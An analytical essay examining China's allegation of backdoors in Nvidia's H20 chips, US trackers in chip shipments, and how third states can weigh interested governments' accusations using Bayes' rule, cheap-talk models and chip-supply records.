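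Outside experts had little to assess. Paul Triolo, a China technology analyst at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, said he was "skeptical" and pointed to the lack of detail, according to a reader's comment on Schneier (2025), *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*. Schneier, a security specialist, reported the accusation without judging it.

### How could anyone test the charge?

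An independent laboratory could examine the firmware and the silicon. Its staff would extract the firmware and check what it does at start-up, which is difficult if Nvidia has encrypted it. To examine the silicon, they would grind a chip down layer by layer, photograph each layer and look for circuits with no legitimate purpose. This destroys the chip, so they would learn only about the samples they chose. A modern AI chip has tens of billions of transistors, and a shut-off circuit might need very few of them.

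Design documents would make the search easier, because the examiners could compare the photographs with the plans. But Nvidia would choose which documents to hand over, and it has commercial reasons not to give its designs to a government that supports its competitors. American export rules might also forbid sharing them. A laboratory in a country that both governments trust could hold the documents instead, if the governments could agree on one.

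Monitoring network traffic is cheaper. An AI chip normally reaches the internet only through its server, so the operator can record everything that goes in or out. A chip can establish its location by exchanging messages with several distant servers and timing the replies, and these messages would show up in the record. But a function that has not yet been activated would send nothing, and a short signal could be hidden in an ordinary software update.

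Readers of Schneier's post discussed an operator who cuts the chip's connection so that a shut-off command can't reach it. A designer could make the chip stop whenever it loses contact with its maker, but the operator would discover this as soon as the chips went offline. Another reader suggested a chip that detects the isolation and fails a few years later, which no short test would catch.

All of these tests can miss a hidden function that activates only under a condition the testers never create, such as a date, a number of running hours or a particular string of data. If the trigger were a secret 64-bit number, a tester who tried a billion values every second would need almost 600 years to go through all of the roughly 18 billion billion possibilities. Clean results should make a backdoor seem less likely, but they can't rule one out.

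Nvidia could not have fully met the demand for proof, whatever it submitted, while Beijing needed only one H20 with a working shut-off circuit to prove its case. It had plenty of H20s and skilled engineers. It might have found something and kept quiet, perhaps to protect its methods or avoid a row during trade talks. But a published finding would have embarrassed Washington and put buyers everywhere off American chips, so the lack of one is moderately good evidence that Chinese engineers found nothing.

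### How the matter ended

The regulator does not appear to have published a ruling. Chinese authorities sent notices to a range of companies discouraging them from using the H20, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). The guidance was strongest for government and national security work. A sincere regulator would start there, but those are also the buyers the state can most easily make switch to Chinese chips. On 22 August, 德正 (2025) reported for the German broadcaster DW that Jensen Huang had confirmed China had asked about backdoors and said Nvidia had made it very clear that the H20 had none.

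China's later treatment of the H200 casts some doubt on how seriously its officials took the danger of hidden off switches in Nvidia chips. They held back most H200s too, but let some reach China's big internet companies. A government convinced of the danger would hesitate to let its largest technology firms depend on those chips. This is weak evidence, though, because it might still accept the risk for commercial work if domestic chips were too scarce.

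### Trackers in shipments

Two weeks after the summons, Reuters published a story that seemed to confirm Beijing's allegation. It reported that US authorities had secretly put location trackers in shipments of AI chips that they suspected were headed illegally for China (*US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China*, carried in The Citizen). Two people with direct knowledge described the tactic, and five others in the server trade said they were aware of it. In one 2024 case, a shipment of Dell servers with Nvidia chips had large trackers on the boxes and smaller ones hidden in the packaging and even inside the servers. The larger trackers can be about the size of a smartphone.

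All of these sources were anonymous, but their interests differed. Two were resellers in China who dealt in the controlled chips and said they routinely searched shipments for trackers. They had little to gain from inventing the story. Court papers from August 2025 partly support them. The papers quote a text message in which an alleged smuggler tells a partner to look carefully for a tracker on servers containing H200s. The message shows that smugglers expected trackers, but not that they had found one.

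The tactic is also old, though its use on semiconductor shipments is relatively new, according to Fortune's *U.S. secretly tracked AI shipments* (2025). In 1985 US customs officers with a search warrant intercepted a crate from Hughes Aircraft, an American defence company, and put a tracking device in it, according to a court decision that Reuters reviewed. The FBI and Homeland Security Investigations declined to comment, and the Commerce Department did not respond. Dell said it was not aware of any such government initiative. Nvidia replied, "We don't install secret tracking devices in our products", as quoted in The Nation Thailand's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* (2025). Its denial is compatible with the report, because nobody had accused Nvidia of installing them.

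This claim is much easier to check than the one about the H20. A reseller can remove a tracker from a box and photograph it, and one of Reuters' sources had seen pictures and videos of people doing so. If agents got a warrant for the device, they can more easily use what it records in a criminal trial, where defence lawyers can question them about it. A third country could ask its customs officers to open a suspect crate.

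The report adds little to the case against the H20. Agents put the trackers in particular shipments under investigation to learn whether those shipments would end up in China. The US government already knew that H20s were going to China, because Nvidia made them for that market and had permission to sell them there. The main reason for tracking was therefore missing, though a location function might still have shown which Chinese site was using the chips. The report does show that American agents were willing to tamper with American hardware after it left the factory, sometimes without telling the company that made it.

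China's foreign ministry had told Reuters that it was not aware of the matter, but on 15 August a commentary from Xinhua, the state news agency, referred to the "instincts of a surveillance empire", as Daily Sabah's *China calls US 'surveillance empire' over chip shipment trackers* (2025) reported. China Daily, a state newspaper, quoted the head of a telecoms industry association as saying that such behaviour fuelled Chinese companies' distrust of Nvidia. But the trackers were evidence about US law enforcement, and Nvidia was involved because the tracked shipments contained its chips.

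### "Smears" and "pretexts"

Beijing also alleges that Washington makes up its accusations. It said so several times in November 2026, when the scandal over Huang and Megaspeed dominated the news. Huang had admitted to an affair, reportedly with a former Megaspeed executive who US officials believe worked for Chinese intelligence.

- On 9 November the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the spying allegation "groundless" and "nothing but a smear against China" (Xinhua's *China rejects spy allegation linked to Nvidia CEO* (2026)).
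- On 12 November his colleague Mao Ning told Washington to stop fabricating "spy" narratives "as a pretext for imposing a technological blockade" (The Straits Times' *US using spy claims related to Nvidia's Jensen Huang*).
- On 17 November, the day after the US released its remote-access rule, Guo said that Washington was abusing export controls, and described them as "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" (Global Times).

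Mao made two separate claims in one sentence. One is that the spying story is false. The ministry offered no evidence for this, but it would struggle to do so even if it were right, because a government can't prove that someone was never its agent, just as Nvidia can't prove that a chip has no hidden function. The Straits Times' account gives only what US officials think, so an outsider can't settle the matter from either side's statements.

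Mao also claims that the story is a pretext, which could be true even if the woman was a spy. The record supports part of this claim. Washington began restricting chips in 2022, and critics of China were asking Congress to limit remote access in March 2026, months before the scandal broke. The scandal therefore can't be the reason for the controls. But the remote-access rule came out days after Huang resigned, and Commerce blacklisted Megaspeed the same month. Officials who already wanted tighter controls seem to have used the scandal to get them. Policy often changes this way without anyone fabricating anything.

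Outsiders can learn very little from the wording of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's responses. When a reporter asked in August 2025 about claims that China used foreign ports for espionage, the spokesman Lin Jian accused the US of "smearing" China and "overstretching the concept of security" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Remarks on August 13, 2025*, 2025). A year later he dismissed American allegations against Chinese technology companies as "fact-distorting fabrications" (Xinhua, *China refutes U.S. allegations aimed at Chinese tech firms*, 2026). If the ministry responds in much the same way to every accusation, its responses can't help anyone separate the true accusations from the false ones.

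A specific denial would be stronger evidence. The ministry could say, for example, that no company based in mainland China had rented chips from Megaspeed, and investigators in Singapore or Malaysia could compare that with customer records. If the denial were false, Beijing would risk being caught by a government whose goodwill it wants, a risk it did not take in its November statements.

### What Beijing stood to gain

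The H20 charge helped Chinese chipmakers. Ten days before the summons, the Ministry of State Security, China's main intelligence agency, warned on WeChat that foreign chips might contain backdoors and suggested domestic ones for the most confidential positions. Yuyuantiantian complained that the H20 was unsafe, slow and used too much energy, and concluded that consumers could choose not to buy it. Energy use has no bearing on whether a chip has a secret off switch, so including it suggests that security was not the only concern.

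Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had made this argument easier by saying publicly that the H20 was not an advanced chip and that selling it could help curb Huawei's growth in China. Geopolitechs reports that Chinese scepticism about the chip then rose sharply. Beijing thus had a good commercial reason to reject the H20 even if its engineers considered it safe.

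The charge had a downside for Beijing, however. In July 2025 a group of Democratic senators complained that the H20 gave China capabilities that its own chips could not. If they were right, Beijing was discouraging its companies from buying hardware they needed. Governments sometimes do this for industrial policy and sometimes for security, so it shows that Beijing was serious about keeping the H20 out, but not which of the two motives it had.

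The summons could also have given Beijing leverage in trade talks. American and Chinese negotiators had met in Stockholm on 29 July and had yet to make a final announcement on tariffs when the regulator acted two days later. A summons is useful for bargaining because the regulator can drop it without reversing a formal decision. The fallout from Micron's failed review drew the US commerce secretary and the Senate majority leader into direct negotiations with Beijing. But the timing also has an innocent explanation. A week before the summons, the White House had published its AI Action Plan, in which it told officials to explore using "new and existing location verification features" on AI chips. A regulator worried about tracking would have reacted at about the same time.

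Beijing was also speaking to other governments. On 17 November Guo accused Washington of interfering in China's technological cooperation with other countries and disrupting global supply chains. Lin stressed in August 2026 that Chinese companies obey local laws abroad. The Qianxin specialist whom Yuyuantiantian quoted advised "other countries" to find substitutes for American hardware and build their own software. For a country choosing between Nvidia and Huawei, an American backdoor would be a reason to pick Huawei, or at least to avoid depending on either.

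### What is true in the complaint

Washington is open about wanting to hold China back. The 2022 controls explicitly targeted China's military, and the AI Action Plan refers more broadly to "denying our foreign adversaries access to this resource". Since civilian and military AI run on the same chips, a rule aimed at the Chinese military also slows Chinese companies. "Long-arm jurisdiction" is also a fair description of a rule that covers data centres anywhere in the world.

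"Blockade" goes too far, since Washington licensed H200s for some of China's largest companies and Beijing kept most of the chips out. The word fits the newer Blackwell and Rubin chips better, because Washington still refuses to let Nvidia sell those to China.

The complaint about tracking also has some basis. Members of Congress proposed tracking chips, the White House told officials to study it, and NVIDIA confirmed that some American policymakers want kill switches. The word "existing" in the AI Action Plan implies that some chips already have features that could help locate them. But Congress was debating the proposed mechanisms in public, while the regulator alleged hidden functions in a chip already on sale. If Congress passed the bill, Beijing could accurately say that American chips contain trackers, but that would not show that the H20 had one in July 2025.

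## How far should an interested accuser's word change your mind?

An accusation should change a neutral observer's mind only if the accuser would have been less likely to make it if it were false. A government that accuses its rival at every opportunity tells outsiders little by doing so again. We can calculate how little with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new information. The numbers in the following example are illustrative, because nobody has measured how often Washington or Beijing makes false charges about chips.

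### A worked example

Suppose a third state thinks there is a 30% chance that a Chinese company has broken the US export rules. This starting figure is the *prior*. If the company has broken them, the accuser makes a charge 90% of the time. If it hasn't, the accuser still makes one 60% of the time, either because it has misread a tip or because the charge is useful.

Now imagine 1,000 such situations. In 300 there is a violation, and the accuser makes 270 true charges. In the other 700 there is none, and it makes 420 false charges. The third state hears 690 charges, of which 270, or 39%, are true. A charge therefore raises the chance of a violation from 30% to only 39%. This revised figure is the *posterior*.

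A more careful accuser, which makes a charge in only 10% of the innocent situations, would make 70 false charges alongside the same 270 true ones. Its charge raises the chance of a violation to 79%. It is more credible than the habitual accuser only because it makes fewer false charges.

Bayes' rule puts this in a formula, where the vertical bar means "given":

P(violation | charge) = P(charge | violation) × P(violation) ÷ P(charge)

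The same rule is simpler in odds. A 30% chance is odds of 3 to 7. To update the odds, an observer multiplies them by the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of a signal if the charge is true divided by its probability if the charge is false. The habitual accuser's ratio is 90 ÷ 60 = 1.5, which turns 3 to 7 into 4.5 to 7, or 39%. The careful accuser's ratio is 90 ÷ 10 = 9, which gives 27 to 7, or 79%.

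An accuser's silence is also evidence. The habitual accuser stays silent in 30 of the 300 guilty situations and 280 of the 700 innocent ones, so its silence lowers the chance of a violation from 30% to about 10% (30 in 310). Because it accuses so readily, its silence is stronger evidence than its charge. But governments sometimes keep quiet for diplomatic reasons. If the accuser dropped a third of its charges, true and false alike, to protect a summit, a charge would still raise the chance to 39%, but silence would lower it only to 22%.

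If the accused would deny a charge whether or not it was true, the denial has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1 and shouldn't change your estimate. The Chinese foreign ministry's standard replies come close to this. Repeating an accusation adds no evidence either. If you start at 30% and an official's accusation multiplies the odds by 1.5, your estimate should rise to 39%, even if three newspapers quote that official. Counting the three reports as separate accusations would wrongly raise it to 59%.

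### Adding something others can check

An *observable* is a physical or digital trace of compute that someone other than the accuser could check. Suppose one such trace appears in 80% of true cases and 5% of false ones, a likelihood ratio of 16. Then the trace will appear in 216 of the habitual accuser's 270 true charges and only 21 of its 420 false ones. If an independent inspector finds the trace, the chance of a violation rises from 39% to 91% (216 in 237).

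The trace changes the observer's estimate far more than the accusation did. On its own, the trace would raise the estimate from 30% to 87%, nearly as high as the two together.

If the inspector looks and finds nothing, the chance that the charge is true falls to 12%. Finding a signal can support a charge only if not finding it weakens the charge. The American official predicted that DeepSeek would remove the traces of Blackwell chips. That could explain away a missing trace only if a guilty company could easily remove it, but then the trace would appear in far fewer than 80% of true cases.

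Observers who start with different priors will still disagree, but less once there is a trace. The table applies the same ratios to three countries other than the US and China.

| Chance before | After the habitual accuser's charge | After its silence | Charge, and trace found | Charge, but no trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7% | 1% | 56% | 2% |
| 30% | 39% | 10% | 91% | 12% |
| 60% | 69% | 27% | 97% | 32% |

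A government that thought a violation very unlikely could reasonably see the trace and still want more evidence.

The multiplication also assumes that, among innocent cases, the trace is no more common where the accuser has made a charge than where it has not. This assumption fails if the accuser looks for traces before making a charge.

### What a search can hide

Suppose there is no violation anywhere, and the accuser inspects 20 sites, each with a 5% chance of a false trace. The chance that all 20 come up clean is 0.95^20, or 36%, so the accuser has a 64% chance of finding at least one false trace. If it publishes only one, a third state that assumes the accuser inspected only that site will put the chance of a violation at 91%.

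The correct figure is much lower. Suppose a true charge means that exactly one of the 20 sites has smuggled chips. An accuser that searches all 20 will find at least one trace 92% of the time if the charge is true and 64% of the time if it is false. The likelihood ratio falls from 16 to about 1.4, and the chance of a violation rises only from 39% to 48%.

Publishing all 20 results would help the third state decide where to look next. But if exactly one site shows the trace, the third state has learned nothing about whether there is a violation, because the probability of exactly one trace is about 38% whether one of the sites is guilty or none is. Twenty innocent sites produce one false trace on average. If a neutral inspector then ran a fresh test of the same accuracy at that site, a second positive would raise the chance of a violation to 89%. The fresh test's errors must have different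 causes from the first test's, though. If a legitimate local factory's power use caused the first false trace, for example, measuring the site's power again would repeat the mistake.

A biased investigator can still be useful. In *Opinions as Incentives*, Che and Kartik (2007) modelled a decision maker choosing among advisers who share its goals but start with different beliefs about the facts. An adviser who disagrees more has a stronger incentive to gather information, but discloses less of what it finds. They still conclude that the decision maker should choose an adviser with at least some difference of opinion. Similarly, Washington has probably searched for diverted chips harder than Malaysia or Singapore would have, and a third state would lose a lot by ignoring what Washington finds. That state should also ask how many places Washington looked.

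The same question applies to outside researchers. Unemployment Labs reported a match between DeepSeek's V4 and Blackwell chips. That match would be weaker evidence if the group had compared many models with many kinds of chip and published only the striking result.

### What costless words can convey

The example assumed that the accuser speaks more often when there is a violation. Economists have asked when that would be true of *cheap talk*, a statement that doesn't in itself make the speaker better or worse off and that the listener cannot check. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) gave the founding result. In its model, a sender knows a number that the receiver does not, and the receiver's action affects them both, but they want somewhat different actions. The paper proved that in equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its behaviour, the sender reports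 only a range that contains the number.

Suppose the number of smuggled chips is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100,000. The third state wants its response to suit the true number, and the accuser wants a response that would suit 10,000 more. If the third state believed exact figures, the accuser would always add 10,000, so the third state cannot believe them. The accuser can credibly convey, at most, whether the number is below or above 30,000.

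- If the accuser says "below", the third state responds as if there were 15,000 chips, the middle of that range.
- If it says "above", the third state responds as if there were 65,000.
- An accuser who knows that there are exactly 30,000 would like a response suited to 40,000, which is 25,000 away from either response. It is indifferent between the two statements.
- With fewer chips than that, it prefers the response to "below", and with more it prefers the response to "above". It therefore has no reason to lie.

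The dividing line moves down as the accuser's bias grows. If the accuser wants a response suited to at least 25,000 extra chips, the line reaches zero and the receiver learns nothing from the accusation. Crawford and Sobel show more generally that, under some further assumptions, the receiver does better when the two sides' preferences are more alike. Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in the proof of the main theorem, but the theorem holds, and their *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* gives a correct proof.

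For a third state, this suggests that a precise number from an interested government deserves less trust than a vague claim. A listener who knew Kessler's interests might have concluded from his estimate only that Huawei was not making very many chips, and discarded the figure.

Some of the theorem's assumptions fit the chip dispute badly. It assumes that the sender knows the truth exactly, but Washington may be guessing. It assumes that the receiver knows how much the sender's goals differ from its own, but nobody in Kuala Lumpur can be sure how much an unnamed American official wants tighter controls. It also assumes that lying has no consequences, but a government caught lying will find it harder to persuade anyone next time.

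The last of these matters most for the worked example. If nothing restrained a motivated accuser, it would accuse in 100% of cases, innocent or guilty, and its charges would have a likelihood ratio of 1. The habitual accuser makes charges in only 60% of innocent cases, compared with 90% of guilty ones, because something holds it back, such as the risk of exposure, a cautious legal department or officials who dislike lying. A third state deciding how much to trust a charge should therefore ask what would have happened to the accuser if the charge had been false.

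### Speaking to two audiences

A second audience may keep an accuser from lying. In *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, Farrell and Gibbons (1989) studied a sender who knows which of two situations is real and speaks to two receivers, each of whom then chooses between two actions. They show that a sender who would lie to either receiver in private may tell the truth when both are listening.

Suppose an export-control agency can tell foreign governments that smuggling is going on. If they believe it, their customs officers help the agency, and it gains 3 points whether or not the charge is true. The agency's own legislature dislikes the news because it suggests the agency has failed. If the legislature believes the charge and the smuggling is real, the agency loses only 2 points, because the legislature also provides money to fix the problem. If the legislature believes the charge and there is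 no smuggling, the agency loses 4 points, because it must spend a year trying to fix a problem that does not exist.

The agency would always make the charge if it spoke only to foreign governments, and never if it spoke only to the legislature. In public, it gains 3 − 2 = 1 point from a true charge and loses 4 − 3 = 1 point from a false one, so it tells the truth. Farrell and Gibbons call this *mutual discipline*. Their own example is a firm that always wants a high credit rating and low wage demands. Neither its lenders nor its union could believe what it told them privately, but it may be credible when it speaks to both together.

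A second audience can also make a speaker less honest, which Farrell and Gibbons call *subversion*. They suggest that if every statement in treaty negotiations were public, leaders might perform for the public, leaving "only vacuous posturing". A charge that Washington made privately to Beijing or Singapore might therefore be more honest than the same charge at a press conference, if Washington's relationship with that listener gave it a reason to be honest. Farrell and Gibbons did not work out what a listener should infer when a speaker chooses to speak privately.

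Mutual discipline constrains some American accusers more than others. A named Commerce official who admits that banned chips are reaching China embarrasses the department that runs the controls. The State Department official who accused DeepSeek in June 2025 risked less, because the official was anonymous and another department would take most of the blame. Beijing faced no such constraint when it made its charge about the H20, because it gained if either of its two main audiences, Chinese companies and foreign buyers of American chips, believed the charge.

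Farrell and Gibbons assume that neither receiver's payoff depends on what the other does. Southeast Asian governments don't fit this assumption well, since smugglers shut out of Singapore may move to Malaysia. The receivers must also know roughly what the sender stands to gain from each of them. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, Battaglini and Makarov found that adding an audience changed what senders communicated, and that more information got through in the versions of the game where the theory allows honest communication. Participants in a laboratory have less at stake than governments, but the experiment suggests that people respond to this kind of incentive even if they haven't studied the mathematics.

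### Listening to a known hawk

A biased adviser can be worth hearing because of the bias, if the listener knows which way it runs. In *The value of biased information*, Calvert (1985) used a model to show that a rational decision maker who receives imperfect advice should, in some reasonable circumstances, prefer advisers who share its leanings, even if they are no easier to consult. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied the argument to foreign policy. When a biased adviser makes an unexpected recommendation, the leader learns something a neutral adviser could not have conveyed.

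In the worked example, suppose a third state will suspend a data centre's licence unless the chance of a violation falls below 11%. A neutral adviser is right 75% of the time, whether or not there was a violation. If the adviser says there was none, the chance falls from 30% to 12.5%. The state would still suspend the licence, so the adviser's opinion could never change its decision. The habitual accuser's silence lowers the chance to just under 10%, which is enough to make the state hold off.

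By the same reasoning, a reluctant accuser's charge deserves more weight. If a government that trades heavily with China makes a charge in only half of true cases and 5% of false ones, its likelihood ratio is 10, so its charge raises the chance from 30% to 81%. Its silence lowers the chance only to 18%, because it often says nothing about real violations.

This is why Moolenaar's reference to DeepSeek's legal H800s counted for more than Nvidia's. But the listener has to know the speaker's real leanings. An unnamed official could be a hawk or a dove, and a hawk who knows that reluctant accusers are more credible may pretend to be reluctant.

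### Do two opposed accusers reveal the truth between them?

The United States and China want the world to believe opposite things, and a third state might hope to learn the truth by listening to both, as a jury does with a prosecutor and a defence lawyer. Whether this works depends on how freely each side can lie. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* explains that economists usually study one of two extremes. These are cheap talk, in which the speaker can lie freely, and verifiable disclosure, in which the speaker can withhold information but can't lie, because the listener can check whatever the speaker shows.

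Vaccari (2023), in *Competition in costly talk*, considers two fully informed senders with conflicting interests. The decision maker learns nothing from them if they can lie freely, and everything if their information is verifiable. A Chinese denial following an American charge is close to the first case, since each side would have said much the same thing whatever the facts were. Adding the denial therefore leaves the chance of a violation at 39%.

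Vaccari's own model is in between. Each sender can misstate the facts, but larger misstatements carry larger penalties. In the equilibria he finds most plausible, each sender sometimes tells the truth and otherwise exaggerates. When their reports point to different actions, the decision maker knows at least one is misreporting, and divides the burden of proof between them according to their biases and their penalties for lying. If the two senders are alike in every respect, the decision maker follows whichever made the more extreme report.

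What a speaker risks by lying differs between the United States and China, and also within each government. An American prosecutor risks more by making a false claim than an anonymous official or a foreign ministry spokesman does. A third state should presumably put more of the burden of proof on whoever risks less by lying, and judge this for each statement rather than for each country.

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) tests the common belief that competition between interested parties who provide verifiable information brings out all the relevant facts. It finds that this depends on the listener. A sophisticated listener who understands the issue and the parties' preferences may not need competition to learn the truth, while an unsophisticated or poorly informed listener generally can't rely on competition alone. If the parties' interests are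 sufficiently opposed, however, competition can reduce or even remove the listener's need for expertise and strategic thinking. In other settings, the listener needs both competition and "a sophisticated skepticism".

A sceptical third state treats whatever a party leaves out as bad for that party. If an accuser shows one trace and does not say how many sites it searched, the state assumes that it searched a great many. An accuser that checked only one site would therefore want to prove it, since its trace is much stronger evidence than the state supposes. Once such accusers have come forward, the state can infer that any accuser still silent checked at least two sites, so those that checked exactly two have reason to say so. The same reasoning applies to longer searches, so every accuser except the one with the longest search gains by disclosing how many sites it checked.

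This chain of reasoning works only if accusers can prove how many sites they searched and have no other reason for secrecy. The number is hard to prove because an unreported search leaves little evidence. An intelligence agency may also refuse to describe its search to protect a source, so a third state that always assumes the worst when an accuser withholds details will sometimes dismiss an honest charge.

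The economists Gentzkow and Kamenica restate Milgrom and Roberts' condition for full revelation as a requirement that, whatever the truth is, some party wants it known. The chip dispute may not meet this condition. American hawks want it known if DeepSeek smuggled Blackwells, and Beijing wants it known if DeepSeek did not, but Beijing would have to prove a negative. To show that a data centre in Inner Mongolia has no smuggled Blackwells, it would have to let outsiders inspect the site, which would reveal how much compute China has. China might well refuse even if it were innocent. Nvidia faced the same problem over the H20.

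There may also be facts that neither government wants known. The White House reportedly held back from blacklisting DeepSeek before Trump met Xi, and Beijing had no reason to publish the case against a Chinese company. A third country relying on the two rivals to expose each other would have learned of this only through a leak.

Competition between accusers does not always lead them to disclose more, even when they can commission evidence as well as talk. *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (2020) reviews some earlier models in which competition increased disclosure and others in which it had the opposite effect. Its own model, in which rivals compete to influence a decision maker's beliefs, always has an equilibrium in which everyone reveals everything. But the rivals in that model reveal the truth by commissioning reports that the decision maker can rely on. To get such reports about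 US or Chinese compute, a third state would need experts it trusted, and neither government has yet allowed such experts into the relevant sites.

### When does a government choose to blame?

None of these models is specifically about states. The closest formal model of one state accusing another is about cyberattacks. *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame* (Edwards, Furnas and colleagues, 2017) describes a "blame game" in which an attacker decides whether to attack and the victim then decides whether to blame it publicly. For chips, the attack would be a Chinese company's evasion of the controls, and the victim would be Washington.

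The attacker may or may not be *vulnerable*, meaning that blame would hurt it. The victim may or may not be *knowledgeable* about this. If the victim blames a vulnerable attacker, it gains g. If it blames one that is not vulnerable, it pays a cost, C, because it looks weak or invites retaliation. If it does nothing, it pays a cost, n, such as public anger at its inaction. A victim that does not know whether the attacker is vulnerable, but thinks there is a probability v that it is, should blame when

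v > (C − n) ÷ (g + C)

With invented values of C = 4, n = 1 and g = 2, the threshold is 3 ÷ 6, or 50%. If a coming summit makes a failed accusation more damaging and raises C to 9, the threshold rises to 8 ÷ 11, or 73%. If a scandal makes inaction more damaging and raises n to 3 while C stays at 4, the threshold falls to 1 ÷ 6, or 17%. This is consistent with Washington's treatment of Megaspeed, which Commerce blacklisted only after the Nvidia scandal broke. A rise in n could explain the blacklisting as well as new evidence could, though an outsider who saw only the blacklisting might have thought that new evidence had come in.

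The probability in the formula is the chance that blame would hurt the accused. The victim in the model already knows that an attack has happened. A victim can be sure who attacked it and still keep quiet. Edwards and colleagues give the example of Japan, which did not accuse China directly when China halted rare earth exports during a dispute over a detained fishing captain. Their example of rising pressure at home is the 2016 theft of emails from the Democratic National Committee, after which Washington publicly blamed Russia even though President Obama doubted that shaming would work.

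Edwards and colleagues state openly that their model leaves out cases in which the victim blames someone it knows to be innocent, which is a large gap for the chip dispute. The model can therefore help explain why a government stays silent about a real violation, and so why the accuser in the worked example makes a charge in only 90% of guilty cases, but it does not explain the 60% figure.

A small extension, which is not in their paper, covers the case where there has been no violation and so no anger at inaction. An accuser that makes a false charge still gains g if the accused is vulnerable and loses C if it is not. With g = 2, C = 4 and an 80% chance that the accused is vulnerable, the accuser can expect 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 points from lying. It will tell the truth only if the expected penalty for being found out is higher than that. A false charge that nobody can check carries almost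 no such penalty, so the accuser can expect to gain from it.

Edwards and colleagues also describe practical difficulties that apply to chips. Early accounts blamed Russia for a large cyberattack on Estonia in 2007, but the only person held responsible and fined was an Estonian citizen of Russian ethnicity. Similarly, a smuggler who sends chips to China may not be working for the Chinese state. When Washington blamed North Korea for the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, outside experts doubted the claim until the FBI provided more evidence. This suggests that an interested government can change experts' minds if it gives them evidence they can examine.

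They also warn that people can fake digital records. Suppose the accuser in the worked example tries to forge the trace whenever there isn't a real one, and succeeds 20% of the time. The trace would then turn up in 84% of true cases and 24% of false ones. Its likelihood ratio would fall from 16 to 3.5, and finding it would raise the chance of a violation to 69% instead of 91%.

### Evidence that is hard to produce if the charge is false

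The most useful question about each piece of evidence is how easily the accuser could have produced it if the charge were false. Accusers tend to address how well the evidence fits the charge instead, but improving the fit does little. If the trace appeared in every true case instead of 80% of them, finding it would make the charge 93% likely instead of 91%. If it appeared in 1% of false cases instead of 5%, finding it would make the charge 98% likely. Evidence that appears in 80% of true cases and 60% of false ones raises the chance only from 39% to 46%, even if it fits the charge perfectly.

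A detailed story is weak evidence if someone could easily have made it up. The account of dismantled servers fitted the charge against DeepSeek well, but anyone who knew how smuggling worked could have written it. The email to a Malaysian official in the Lui case is stronger evidence, because a forger would have risked Malaysia finding no copy in its own records.

The same test works for the accused. An innocent government can sometimes do something a guilty one could not safely imitate, such as letting a neutral inspector visit the site. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) uses a related idea to model a state that wants to reassure a rival that it would not abuse a decisive lead in AI. In the model, the state's payoff from later breaking its word depends on the signal it sent.

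Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an innocent government would open the site 30% of the time, and a guilty one 2% of the time, hoping the inspector would miss something. Opening the site would then lower the estimated chance of a violation from 39% to 4%. Refusing would raise it only to 47%, because most innocent governments would also refuse, to protect other secrets. A third state that treated every refusal as a confession would be wrong more than half the time.

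## What can a count of chips prove?

Chip counts are good evidence that large numbers of American AI chips have reached China illegally. They can also show that chips are missing from a site whose owner claims to have them. But they rarely show that a particular Chinese company holds particular chips, because that takes a record linking a chip to its user, and the people who hold such records often have a reason to hide them.

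### The records a chip leaves behind

TSMC makes Nvidia's chips on wafers, discs of silicon that each hold dozens of chips. It then packages each chip, joining the silicon to *high-bandwidth memory*, the fast stacked memory that AI chips need. The finished chip gets a serial number, and Nvidia sells it, often to a company that builds servers. The server crosses one or more borders, and a data-centre operator installs it. American officials may later make an *end-use check*, a visit to confirm that exported goods are in the place, and put to the use, that the exporter declared.

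The last column of the table gives a rough estimate of how high each record's likelihood ratio would be for the charge that someone diverted the chips to China.

| Record | Who holds it | Who could alter or withhold it | Value as evidence of diversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer output | TSMC for Nvidia; increasingly SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, for Huawei | Beijing, through SMIC; Washington could press TSMC | Almost none, since output is the same wherever the chips go |
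| Packaging and memory | TSMC and the memory makers | The same governments, and South Korea's | Almost none for one chip, but a useful check on totals |
| Serial number | Nvidia and the server maker | Nvidia; anyone holding the server, by copying the label | Very strong if a neutral party finds the chip itself in China |
| Sale | Nvidia, server makers, resellers | Buyers, by using a front company | Weak alone |
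| Customs entry | Each country's customs service | Beijing for its own records; exporters, by false declarations | Moderate where two countries' records conflict |
| Installation | The data-centre operator | The operator | Weak, since a smuggler would also claim to have installed the chips |
| End-use check | The US Commerce Department | Washington; the host government, by refusing entry | Strong if chips are missing, weaker if they seem to be present |

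Even an accurate record can mislead. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the AI industry, Huawei got about $500 million of wafers from TSMC in 2024 through another company, Sophgo. Sophgo has denied doing business with Huawei. If Epoch AI is right, TSMC's order book correctly listed Sophgo as the customer but didn't show that the wafers were for Huawei.

Serial numbers are better evidence than a count. Suppose a neutral inspector finds a server in Shenzhen with a serial number that Nvidia's records match to a buyer in Kuala Lumpur. A server that hadn't been diverted would almost never be there, so the likelihood ratio in favor of diversion could be in the hundreds. But labels are easy to copy. In written testimony to a House committee, the policy analyst Gregory Allen cited a report that smugglers expecting an inspection had copied the serial numbers of servers already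 in China onto other servers. An inspector who read only the labels would have found every serial number they expected.

Customs records help most when two countries have recorded the same trade. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Smuggling would explain the gap. A smuggler has to hide the destination from Malaysian officials but not from Chinese ones, since selling these chips is legal in China. The larger figure also comes from China, the accused country, which had no obvious reason to exaggerate.

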